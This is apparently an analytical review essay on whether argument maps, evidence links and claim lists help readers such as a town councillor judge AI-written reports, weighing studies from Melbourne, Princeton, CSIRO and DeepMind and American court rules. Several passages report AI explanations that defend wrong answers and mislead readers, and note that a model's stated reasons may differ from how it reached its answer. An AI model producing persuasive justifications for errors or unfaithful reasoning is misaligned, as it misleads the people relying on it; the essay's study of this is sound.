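A map of a report's argument is useful to a reader only if it helps them judge the reasoning. Most researchers have instead studied whether students reason better in general after months of drawing maps. Far fewer have studied whether drawing a map of one text helps a person judge that text, or whether reading someone else's map helps. A councillor who received an AI-written report with an AI-drawn map would only read the map.

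### Courses built around mapping

The best-known mapping courses began at the University of Melbourne in the late 1990s. The philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues had students spend most of a semester turning short texts into maps, using software that made the maps easy to redraw. The students took the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) at the start and end of the course. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that their scores rose by about 20%. The better of each student's two results counted for 5% of the course mark, which gave them a reason to try hard both times.

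To compare such gains across different tests, researchers convert them into effect sizes, calculated here as the average gain divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The 20% gain was an effect size of about 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would raise a student from the middle of the class to a score that only about 19% of students had reached at the start.

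Van Gelder had designed the method, the software and the course materials, and had been the only lecturer. Colleagues at Monash University suspected that the gains came mostly from his enthusiasm as the method's founder. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy (2004) describes taking over the lectures to test this. Twardy was a fairly inexperienced teacher, new to the course, and thought the first half went badly. The class of about 135 students still gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with van Gelder's usual 0.8. So the method seems to work without van Gelder as lecturer, although he still taught two of the nine discussion groups and the course used the same materials.

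Neither course had a control group, and students would have made some of the gain anyway, because they mature during a semester and do better on a test they have taken before. Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, pooled 119 results from 52 studies to estimate how much students normally gain. All the studies gave undergraduates a multiple-choice test before and after a course.

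| Type of course | Results | Average gain in one semester | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, no critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.17 |
| Other subjects, some critical thinking | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09–0.43 |
| Philosophy, no critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12–0.39 |
| Critical thinking outside philosophy departments | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08–0.71 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, no maps | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21–0.48 |
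| Critical thinking with maps | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Critical thinking with lots of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67–0.89 |

Courses with maps produced about twice the gain of similar courses without them. The ten results for courses with maps seem to include the seven with lots of practice, because the counts add up to 119 only if they do. If the ten classes were of similar size, students in the three with less practice gained about 0.45 on average, not much more than the 0.34 for courses without maps.

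Van Gelder supervised this thesis, and his team had collected much of the data. He later looked at 26 before-and-after studies and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity and students did a lot of homework. After he subtracted the gain students make just by being at university, about 0.6 remained for mapping courses overall and 0.7 for the intensive ones.

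This subtraction compares classes that differed in their students, teachers and often their tests. Studies without a control group also tend to give somewhat higher results. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reproduces figures from a large meta-analysis of all kinds of critical thinking teaching. The average effect was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in those that compared groups without assigning students at random, and 0.30 in true experiments. The difference of 0.09 between the first and last figures is too small to explain why mapping courses did so much better than others, but the mapping courses may still have had keener students or better teachers.

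A large randomised trial could rule that out. In 2015, van Gelder wrote that nobody had run one comparing a mapping course with an otherwise similar course. It is hard for universities to set up two versions of a course and assign students to them at random, and hard to keep the versions alike except for the maps.

### A harder test at Princeton

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is the best study with a control group. It followed 105 first-year students at Princeton University who took a 12-week seminar between 2013 and 2017. The students worked in groups of two or three to map passages from professional philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They also mapped new texts for homework and revised their maps after detailed feedback. The course required at least ten hours of practice a week.

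The 56 control students came from the same year groups, and the researchers focused on recruiting those who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, at the start and end of the semester. On average, seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and control students got 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.04.

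That number isn't directly comparable with the Melbourne ones. It seems to come from dividing by the standard deviation of the students' *gains*, about 3 questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores, 4.1 questions, as the Melbourne studies did, gives about 0.5. The control students also started with higher scores, and high scorers in this study tended to improve less. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions, or slightly under 0.4 standard deviations. This is still a worthwhile improvement on a test whose questions look nothing like the seminar's exercises.

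A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 on the same readings by students in a large introductory philosophy course. Seminar students scored 7.5 out of 9 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the others. The overall effect size was 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

Davies and colleagues write that before-and-after studies have found benefits for intelligence analysts as well as students. But the size of the measured gain depends heavily on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2013 report to IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, on studies in which students took both the CCTST and the LSAT questions. The CCTST gains were similar to earlier ones, while the LSAT gains were only a third as large. If the same ratio held for the Melbourne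 courses, their gain of 0.8 would fall to less than 0.3.

Nobody has fully explained this gap. Cullen and colleagues suspect the CCTST. Its two versions are not equally difficult, and they share some identical or nearly identical questions, so a student who takes both gets some practice on the test itself. Twardy replies that students on other courses also took the CCTST twice and gained much less. He adds that the mapping exercises, in which students diagram and evaluate a passage, are very different from the test's short multiple-choice puzzles. His reply answers the charge that practice on the test explains the whole difference, but it doesn't explain why the gains were so much smaller on the LSAT.

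### Is it the maps or the practice?

Other teachers have often found smaller gains than van Gelder did. In a blog post, van Gelder replies that these attempts usually leave out a great deal of practice, which he considers the most important ingredient. Practice takes a lot of staff time, so universities tend to keep the maps and drop the exercises. He thinks mapping software makes each hour of practice more effective, but that the gains will be negligible "if the amount of practice your students are doing is negligible".

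The results broadly fit this explanation. *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping* (Carrington, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a study at Monash in which students had mapping tutorials of 30 to 40 minutes a week and gained 0.45 standard deviations, well below the 0.8 at Melbourne.

Carrington and colleagues tested even less intensive training. Accounting and marketing students had one 50-minute session with an expert, then discussed ten or eleven maps in ordinary tutorials and drew one for a group essay. Of the 223 who returned a questionnaire, 68% of the accounting students and 59% of the marketing students agreed that mapping was effective. These are students' opinions of their own progress. Only 25 of the 182 marketing students took the CCTST both times. Their scores improved significantly, but people who volunteer for an hour-long test twice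 are probably unusually motivated.

Van Gelder's reply is reasonable, but it makes the successful courses harder to interpret. If students need lots of practice to improve, lots of practice at analysing arguments in prose might work just as well. The Princeton control students had no such practice, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the intensive teaching. Teaching methods can make a difference without maps. Álvarez Ortiz notes that an introductory philosophy course taught by the Keller Plan, in which students work at their own pace and master each unit before moving on, produced much larger gains than most other philosophy courses.

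A fair comparison would give two groups the same teaching and amount of practice, but have only one of them draw maps. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) comes closest to this. It reports a trial with 81 psychology students in which one group learned critical thinking with argument maps, another learned it with hierarchical outlines (indented lists of main points and the points beneath them), and a control group had no training. Afterwards, both trained groups did better than the controls on inductive reasoning. The mappers also did better than the controls on evaluation, and the outliners did better than the controls on analysis. The mappers and outliners did not differ significantly.

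So most of the benefit may come from setting out an argument's structure, whether in boxes or in an indented list. But the trial was too small to show that maps and outlines are equally good. With about 27 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.75 standard deviations. Maps could be moderately better or worse than outlines, and the trial could have missed it.

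The finding about evaluation, the skill closest to judging a report, is also uncertain. Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (2011), seems to describe the same trial. It reports that the mappers did better than the controls on inductive reasoning, but it reports an advantage in evaluation only for the mappers and outliners combined.

Another result, apparently from the same trial, is less encouraging. In *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015) looked at how well students reason about problems that have no certain answer. They measured beforehand how inclined each student was to think critically, and randomly assigned students to learn with maps, learn with outlines or receive no training. Among the students who learned with maps, those with a low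 inclination improved, but those with a high inclination got worse. The outlining group and even the untrained group improved. The subgroups were so small that this could be a fluke, but it doesn't support the idea that maps help everyone.

Newer research leaves the question open. Fairleigh Dickinson University (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 14 studies, co-written by one of its professors, which found that visualisation tools can significantly improve critical thinking and academic writing. People studying in a second language benefited most. Gains were larger when teachers used the tools for focused, supported exercises than when they spread them across a whole course. This partly conflicts with van Gelder's view that more mapping produces larger gains, although the two reviews cover different tools and skills.

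### Drawing a map of one text

A person who maps a report has to decide what each sentence contributes to the argument, which could expose gaps that are easy to miss when reading. Twardy found that a student's map often showed exactly where the student had gone wrong, which made the misunderstanding much easier to correct.

Some evidence suggests that drawing a map helps people remember a text. In one of the experiments in Dwyer's thesis, students who built maps remembered more of an argument immediately afterwards than students who summarised it in prose, but so did students who wrote outlines. Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, used maps to help Italian university students understand texts, and found that their critical thinking improved over three tests. But all three tests took place within four days and there was no control group, so the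 students may simply have got used to the tests.

The Princeton essays are perhaps the best evidence on judgement, because the grader assessed how well students understood particular readings. But those students had also trained for weeks. None of these studies asked beginners to map one argument and then tested whether they were better at judging its soundness.

There is reason to doubt that argument mapping would make beginners better judges of reasoning. Van Gelder says that even philosophers can find it surprisingly hard to map the argument in a short text. Twardy taught his students the Rabbit Rule for finding unstated premises. They all knew the rule by heart, but for about half the semester they usually failed to apply it, and typically left out the premise the argument most depended on. Twardy thinks people fill in the missing premise without noticing. In the Riverton report, that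 premise is that the lanes caused the fall in injuries. A councillor mapping the report for the first time could easily leave it out, and would then have a tidy map that lacks the step that most needs checking.

### Reading a ready-made map

If an expert or a program draws the map, the reader avoids that difficulty. Davies and colleagues give a good example of how reading a map might improve judgement. When students read a debate in prose, they often count the bad arguments on each side and reject the side that has more. But a conclusion can be true even if some arguments for it are bad, and one strong reason may be enough to establish it. On a map, a reader can cross out the bad reasons and see which ones remain.

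The experiments on reading maps mostly measured memory. In several comparisons, Dwyer gave some students an argument as a map and others the same argument as text. Those who studied the map remembered more of the argument immediately afterwards, with or without colour on the map and across different settings and topics. Dwyer's thesis also covers comprehension and memory after a delay, but its summary reports no advantage for map readers on either.

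Better memory is useful, but a reader can remember a bad argument perfectly and still accept it. A Riverton councillor who studied an argument map might recall the 12 km of lanes, the 20% fall in injuries and both bridge counts, but never ask what had happened in neighbouring towns.

Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments that come closer to the question when they published their Princeton results. Beginners learned to analyse arguments from either diagrams or prose. They then read short texts alongside either a map or a matching description in words, and answered questions about the structure of each argument. Because both groups got the same information, any difference between them would come from the diagram. The experiments still test only whether people can identify an argument's structure, not whether they can tell that a step is weak.

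A map can also make reading harder. *Cognitive effects of argument visualization tools* compares two mapping programs on the principle that people can hold only a limited amount in mind at once, and that using the tool takes up some of that capacity. Someone who has never seen an argument map has to learn what the colours, lines and groupings mean while following the argument.

### Maps drawn by language models

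Language models can now draw argument maps. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that shows a map beside each answer. A group of models checks the map and sends it back for repair if most of them reject it. In the paper's example, the first draft did not connect two supporting reasons to the claim, so the map showed only objections. The repaired version gave the claim a strength of 40%, which rose to 52% when the user corrected one assumption about having enough time for the task.

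Nowak and colleagues tested whether drawing argument maps makes AI models' answers less accurate. They gave two models three sets of questions and compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with four kinds of map. Accuracy fell by as much as 5 points or rose by as much as 3, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of map, with no consistent loss. This removes one objection to AI-drawn maps, but the study measured the accuracy of the models, not that of people who read the maps. The researchers plan to study whether maps help people notice errors planted in the reasoning. They haven't yet compared the checking models' verdicts with human ones. They also point out that a map shows the reasons a model states, which may not be how it reached its answer.

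In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users looked for errors in a model's written reasoning. Several complained about its length, and some couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. In response, the researchers built ReasonDiag, which draws the links between steps, flags steps that seem false or don't follow, and can show how an error spreads to later steps.

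In interviews, 16 people found ReasonDiag helpful for understanding the reasoning and locating errors. But the interviews did not measure whether people caught more errors than they would have in plain text. The diagrams also came with automatic warnings, so even a measured improvement might have come from the warnings rather than the diagrams. Some of the warnings will be wrong, because the software is designed to flag any factual step for which it finds conflicting evidence or no evidence.

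### What carries over to a busy reader

The strongest results come from people who practised for a whole semester. At ten hours a week, the Princeton students would have spent about 120 hours on their 12-week course, while a councillor might spend ten minutes on a map. The course results give no evidence that briefly reading a finished map has any of the same benefit. Some of the benefit may come from drawing the maps, which readers of an AI-drawn map don't do. Cullen and colleagues designed their seminar around evidence that students learn better when they produce explanations themselves, and the teachers rarely explained the readings.

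Untrained readers may also misread the map. The most common mistake among Twardy's students was to treat co-premises, which support a conclusion only when taken together, as separate reasons, and even very bright students kept making it. A reader who makes this mistake with the four co-premises on the Riverton map will think that three good reasons remain after the causal premise fails, when the whole argument has failed. The map's designer could reduce this risk with a sentence beside the four boxes saying that the conclusion needs all of them.

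A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could give untrained people ten minutes with the same flawed report, presented as prose, an outline or a map. They would then count how many people in each group noticed the missing comparison with other towns and how many rejected sound steps.

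## Do linked claims help people check faster and find more errors?

Links to evidence could help readers check a report faster, catch more of its errors, or trust it more nearly as much as it deserves. These benefits don't always occur together. A Riverton councillor might finish early because each link leads straight to the right line of the injury register, or because a page full of links looks so thorough that the councillor stops opening them. Checking time alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a good experiment also plants errors and counts how many of them readers catch. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting an AI system's output even though it is wrong.

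### Faster checking of short texts

SymGen, a method from *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), has a language model write the names of fields in a data table in place of numbers and names. Ordinary code then fills in the values, much as VeriGraph's "bind" command does. When a reader moves the cursor over a number, a label describes it and the matching cell lights up. In 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of these references pointed to the right field. A simpler program that searched the table for matching values got 35% to 46% right, presumably because many numbers in a basketball table are the same.

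Sixty people recruited online then checked such summaries against the tables. Each judged four summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a reward for every right answer. About half the summaries contained an error, which the researchers planted by swapping in another statistic whose value was within 2 of the right one. With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. They were equally likely to spot the errors either way, but felt slightly more confident with links, at 4.63 out of 5 against 4.44.

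The links should have exposed this kind of error. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37, and the link on "38" led to his team's three-point percentage. Perhaps the task was easy enough that people found most errors without the links, since the full table was always on the screen. The study was also fairly small, with at most 120 judgements for each version, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also point out that the words around a number can be wrong even when the reference is right, and the experiment didn't test such errors.

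*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025) reports that, in a 2024 user study by Slobodkin and colleagues, linking answers to passages of text cut the work of fact-checking by as much as 50%, and links to individual sentences were the most efficient. The typical reduction may be smaller. People may check a single sentence fastest when it is the right one, but language models often miss the right one and have been found to cite better in chunks of four or eight sentences.

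Radevski and colleagues tested what happens when the links are poor. Twelve people judged whether an AI-generated answer was correct according to a text. They did this with no highlights, with highlights from a small untrained model, and with highlights from the same model after training.

| What the reader saw | Time per answer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
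| Highlights from the untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Highlights from the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights cut the time people took by 14%. Poor ones cut it by 5%, and people made more mistakes than with no highlights. On one set of questions that combine facts from different articles, the untrained model's F1 for finding the right sentences was 9%, against 78% after training. A reader who trusts highlights this poor will look in the wrong place and may conclude that the answer has no support, or accept a sentence that only seems to support it.

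The differences in accuracy could still be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 11 answers per person in each condition, or 132 answers. If that is right, then compared with no highlights, people got three more answers right with good highlights and nine fewer with poor ones.

### PaperTrail: less trust, same text

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits both the AI's answer and its sources into claims. The user asks a chatbot questions about a set of papers. Software extracts the papers' claims in advance, then extracts the claims in each answer and matches the two lists. Teal cards show claims from the papers that appear in the answer, and red cards show claims that are relevant to the question but missing from the answer. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. The interface can therefore flag some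 omissions, which ordinary citations can't do.

The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on exploring Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticisms. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other. With ordinary citations, clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the source text word for word.

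| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| AI text retained, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mental workload score | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |

PaperTrail made people trust the AI less, but they kept just as much of its text. Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half the participants complained about the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another asked a few questions to verify the chatbot's answers and didn't edit the draft at all.

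The result is weak evidence about whether people caught errors, because the amount of retained text is a poor measure of that. Someone who corrects the only wrong number in a 300-word draft keeps more than 99% of it, while someone who rewrites three accurate paragraphs to suit their own taste keeps much less and counts as relying less on the AI. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so we don't know whether either interface led to better ones.

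Another reason not to read this as a failure of linked claims is that PaperTrail split the chatbot's answers into linked claims, but the draft itself had no links. To check a sentence in the draft, participants had to ask the chatbot a question about it, wait for the reply, and compare the reply's claims with the sentence. A draft with its own links would have tested linked claims more directly.

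It's also unclear whether the fall in trust was an improvement, because that depends on how many mistakes the AI made. Some of the warnings may have been PaperTrail's mistakes, since its extraction method recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two existing datasets. The researchers acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether a claim is flagged because the AI got it wrong or because PaperTrail's list of claims from the papers is incomplete. A reader who sees such a warning may reasonably trust the AI less but still not know what to change.

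### What should sit beside a claim?

A link can open a whole document, a short extract or an AI's explanation of why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared all three. They recruited 162 people online and gave each person 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group of 54 could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last saw an AI-written explanation.

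| Beside the answer | Time per answer | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. A right answer that someone accepts raises the acceptance rate and the accuracy rate equally, so the gap between the two rates depends only on the wrong answers. If people accept a share *w* of the wrong answers, then

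acceptance − accuracy = 0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* − 0.3

For the AI explanations, the gap is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6, meaning people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right, and people who read the explanations accepted nearly all of those. The difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

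The group given three paragraphs caught the most errors and worked faster than the group given the whole article. But it also rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for the whole-article group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they couldn't confirm from the three paragraphs. For simple answers such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people did better with the whole article than with the AI explanation. They also did better with the whole article than with the three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant. Three paragraphs may leave out part of what a summary covers, which could explain such a difference.

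The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the prompt told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but it must often have defended an answer because it was told to. The experiment therefore shows how convincing an AI's defense of an answer can be when readers think the AI is checking it. An AI told to look for faults might have helped them.

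Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a fact-checking program built at Google DeepMind. The program splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether each claim is accurate, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 AI-written sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, while people working without help were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the program was least confident. It got only 60.5% of those right, fewer than people did.

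Of ten groups, averaging 72 people each, nine saw different selections of the program's output and one had no help. The best selection was the search results and quotations, without any of the program's reasoning or verdicts.

| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Program's verdict right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Program's verdict wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |
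| All | 69.3% | 73.3% |

The overall figure for people without help seems slightly too high, since the two separate rates average about 67%. The gain from quotations was therefore between four and six percentage points.

People who also saw the program's claim-by-claim reasoning and verdicts did better still when the program was right, with 86% accuracy. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so this group did no better overall than people with no help, despite having split claims, linked quotations and an explanation for each claim. This weakens the case for putting an AI's verdict next to every claim in a report. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided the over-reliance on the program but didn't help either.

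The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotations. Even if none of the nine forms of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the program's confidence, made people less accurate. So quotations may mostly help beginners, who haven't yet learned to find good evidence themselves.

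An AI's verdict can help people as well as mislead them. The specialists who audited research reports for *DeepFact* became much more accurate with a checking agent's help, but they knew the subject and always had two conflicting answers to choose between. Someone reading a report about an unfamiliar subject has neither advantage, so it is probably safer to show that reader the passage first and hide the AI's verdict until they have formed their own.

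### Checking steps and smaller questions

In all of these experiments, people checked whether a statement matched some evidence. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead asked 125 students to check the reasoning in worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw the solutions in one of four displays: plain text, text shown one step at a time with each quantity in its own colour, a layout resembling computer code, or a diagram with lines between the steps. Each student judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

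| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them without reading would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group did. Finding the faulty step is a better test because it requires understanding the solution. The diagram group found the faulty step 19 percentage points more often than the plain-text group.

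The diagram may not account for all of the improvement. The three interactive displays also had a summary of the problem and coloured quantities, and the accuracy of readers' verdicts didn't differ significantly among them. In pairwise comparisons, readers were not significantly faster with any of the interactive displays than with plain text. The paper reports the same test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so its exact statistics should be read with some caution.

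This is still useful evidence that people can find a bad step more easily when they can see how the steps connect. The trials of argument mapping mostly didn't test this. But a reader can check a step in a school maths problem by redoing the sum, while checking the Riverton conclusion takes evidence about other towns that isn't in the report.

Splitting a task into smaller questions can make such a gap harder to notice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. It answered the subtasks where its confidence was high, people answered the others, and the model combined the results. The researchers tested this on 122 questions where the model's confidence in its own answer had been low. Compared with people answering the whole question alone, this method was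 25 percentage points more accurate on questions about long texts and 10 points more accurate on questions that required searching for facts, but 41.7 points less accurate on a set of hard science questions. These numbers are very rough because the 122 questions came from eight sets. The 41.7-point drop, for instance, could be five questions out of 12.

The method did not help with questions about deception, because the subtasks could leave out the deception itself. Some of these questions asked people to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was being deceptive, so people could answer every subtask correctly without considering the actual question. A program could make the same mistake with the Riverton report by creating subtasks for the length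 of the lanes, the injuries and the bridge count, but none for what caused the injuries to fall.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy on the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. On the others they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The researchers contrast this with the subtask method, which they say avoided over-reliance because people didn't see the model's answers. But elsewhere they write that people did see them, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

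### From one claim to a whole report

In most of these tasks, a person judged one short item. PaperTrail's drafts were longer, but still only about 300 words. A reader of a long report has to decide what to check, remember how the parts fit together, and notice when something necessary is missing from the argument.

Small time savings on each claim also leave readers with a lot of checking. At the speeds in the CSIRO study, checking 100 claims would take about 76 minutes against whole articles and 55 minutes against three paragraphs. That saving is worthwhile, but many readers of a business report don't have 55 minutes. Claims in research reports are also usually harder to check than those in the study, where participants checked short answers against news articles written for the public.

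None of the experiments measured whether linked claims make people better or worse at rejecting a conclusion that doesn't follow from true premises. For the Riverton report, the results suggest that links would help the councillor confirm the 20% fall in injuries more quickly. The results give no reason to expect links to make the councillor think of the neighbouring towns, because the report contains no claim about those towns to link. The councillor might spend the time saved thinking about the conclusion, or might just finish earlier.

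### Do readers open the links?

A link can help only a reader who opens it, and these experiments can't show how many readers would. Checking was the purpose of most of the tasks, several studies paid people to do it, and the researchers excluded some of the people who didn't.

In the CSIRO study, participants had to click a button to see the evidence. The researchers discarded responses to an article from participants in the paragraph or explanation group who opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers, and from participants in the whole-article group who never opened the article. They replaced anyone whose responses to two or more of the three articles were discarded for this reason or for rushing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed their study, including some who had rushed through both tasks without using the system's features. These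 exclusions make sense for studying how evidence affects people who read it, but they may have removed the participants who most resemble a busy councillor.

The people who remained in the PaperTrail study clicked on the evidence features an average of 12 times with the claim panels and 8 times with ordinary citations. The numbers varied so much from person to person that the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers can't tell whether the extra clicks came from careful checking or from confusion about the interface. One participant, a professional researcher, said, "I did not have to actually read any of the papers", and thought the AI was close enough to get the task done.

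Unopened links might even do harm. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations made people trust AI answers more, although some citations were invented or misrepresented their sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader has a 50% chance of catching a serious error in a report without links. With links, the chance rises to 80% for readers who open them, but falls to 40% for those who are merely reassured by seeing them. If one reader in five opens the links, the average chance is

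0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

which is slightly worse than having no links. With these numbers, at least a quarter of readers would have to open the links before the report was any safer with them.

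## Does a list of claims hide the reasoning from the reader?

People reading ordinary prose follow an argument partly through its order, its emphasis and connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". A list of claims can remove all of these. Suppose a program splits the Riverton report and sorts the claims by source, so that a reader can check everything from one document at once:

1. The bridge counter showed 1,000 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2024. (Counter records)
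2. The bridge counter showed 1,300 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2025. (Counter records)
3. Riverton opened 12 km of protected cycle lanes in May 2025. (Council notice)
4. Cycling injuries fell from 50 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (Injury register)
5. The lanes made cycling safer. (No source)

The bridge counts now come first and look like the main finding. In the report they only support the conclusion, by suggesting that cycling had not declined. The list doesn't show this, and the conclusion looks like just another fact, but without a source.

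The program could keep the claims in their original order and record which ones the conclusion depends on. That would partly answer the objection, but the reader would still have to rebuild the argument from its pieces. Some American courts have made lawyers and judges work with lists like this since the 1980s, and their experience gives some idea of how much of the argument is lost.

### Numbered facts in court

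Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court decides a lawsuit without a trial if one side asks for judgment, the two sides have no genuine dispute about any fact that could affect the outcome, and the law entitles the side asking to win. That side is usually the defendant.

In August 2008, the committee that drafts these rules published a detailed procedure for such requests, which became known as "point-counterpoint". Cooper (2014), in *Revising Civil Rule 56*, reproduces the text. It had three steps:

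1. The side asking for judgment files a motion, a brief with its arguments, and a separate statement of facts. The statement lists, in numbered paragraphs, only material facts that nobody can genuinely dispute.
2. The other side answers paragraph by paragraph, accepting or disputing each fact in whole or in part. It also files a brief, and may add numbered facts of its own.
3. The first side replies to any added facts in the same way.

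Both sides had to cite the specific part of the record that supported their position, such as a passage of a witness's sworn testimony. The committee based the procedure on local rules that about 20 federal districts already had (Kravitz, 2009, *Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee*). Supporters said that it disciplined both sides, and that without it motions and responses often failed to address each other.

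Some of the strongest criticism came from lawyers who represent employees in discrimination cases. Cooper gives the example of an employee with an exemplary record who complains about discrimination against a colleague. Two days later, her employer fires her for clocking in ten minutes late. The employer's statement might contain these facts (the wording is invented):

1. Company rules require employees to clock in on time.
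2. The plaintiff clocked in ten minutes late.
3. The company dismissed her for lateness.

She may have to accept the first two, and she can't easily disprove the third. Her case depends on inferring that the lateness was a pretext. To see why someone might infer this, a judge has to consider together her good record, her complaint, the two-day gap and the treatment of other employees who clocked in late. She could add these as numbered facts, but she would first have to answer the employer's facts in the employer's order, and none of hers proves much alone. The lawyers told the committee that the procedure "fractures consideration of the case" and draws attention away from the inferences a jury might make.

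They also disliked that point-counterpoint let the side asking for judgment speak first and last. At a trial, the side that has to prove its case does that. Some lawyers said employers filed vague motions and saved their clearest statement for the reply, when the employee could no longer respond.

### What the judges reported

Unusually many district judges also commented, and most opposed making the procedure a national rule. Kravitz, the judge who chaired the committee, describes the experience of several. Judge Claudia Wilken said that a similar rule in the Northern District of California, in force from 1988 to 2002, made more work and slowed decisions, partly because lawyers repeated the listed facts in their briefs and objected to one another's wording. She thought narrative statements were better, because a judge needs some legally immaterial facts to follow the events.

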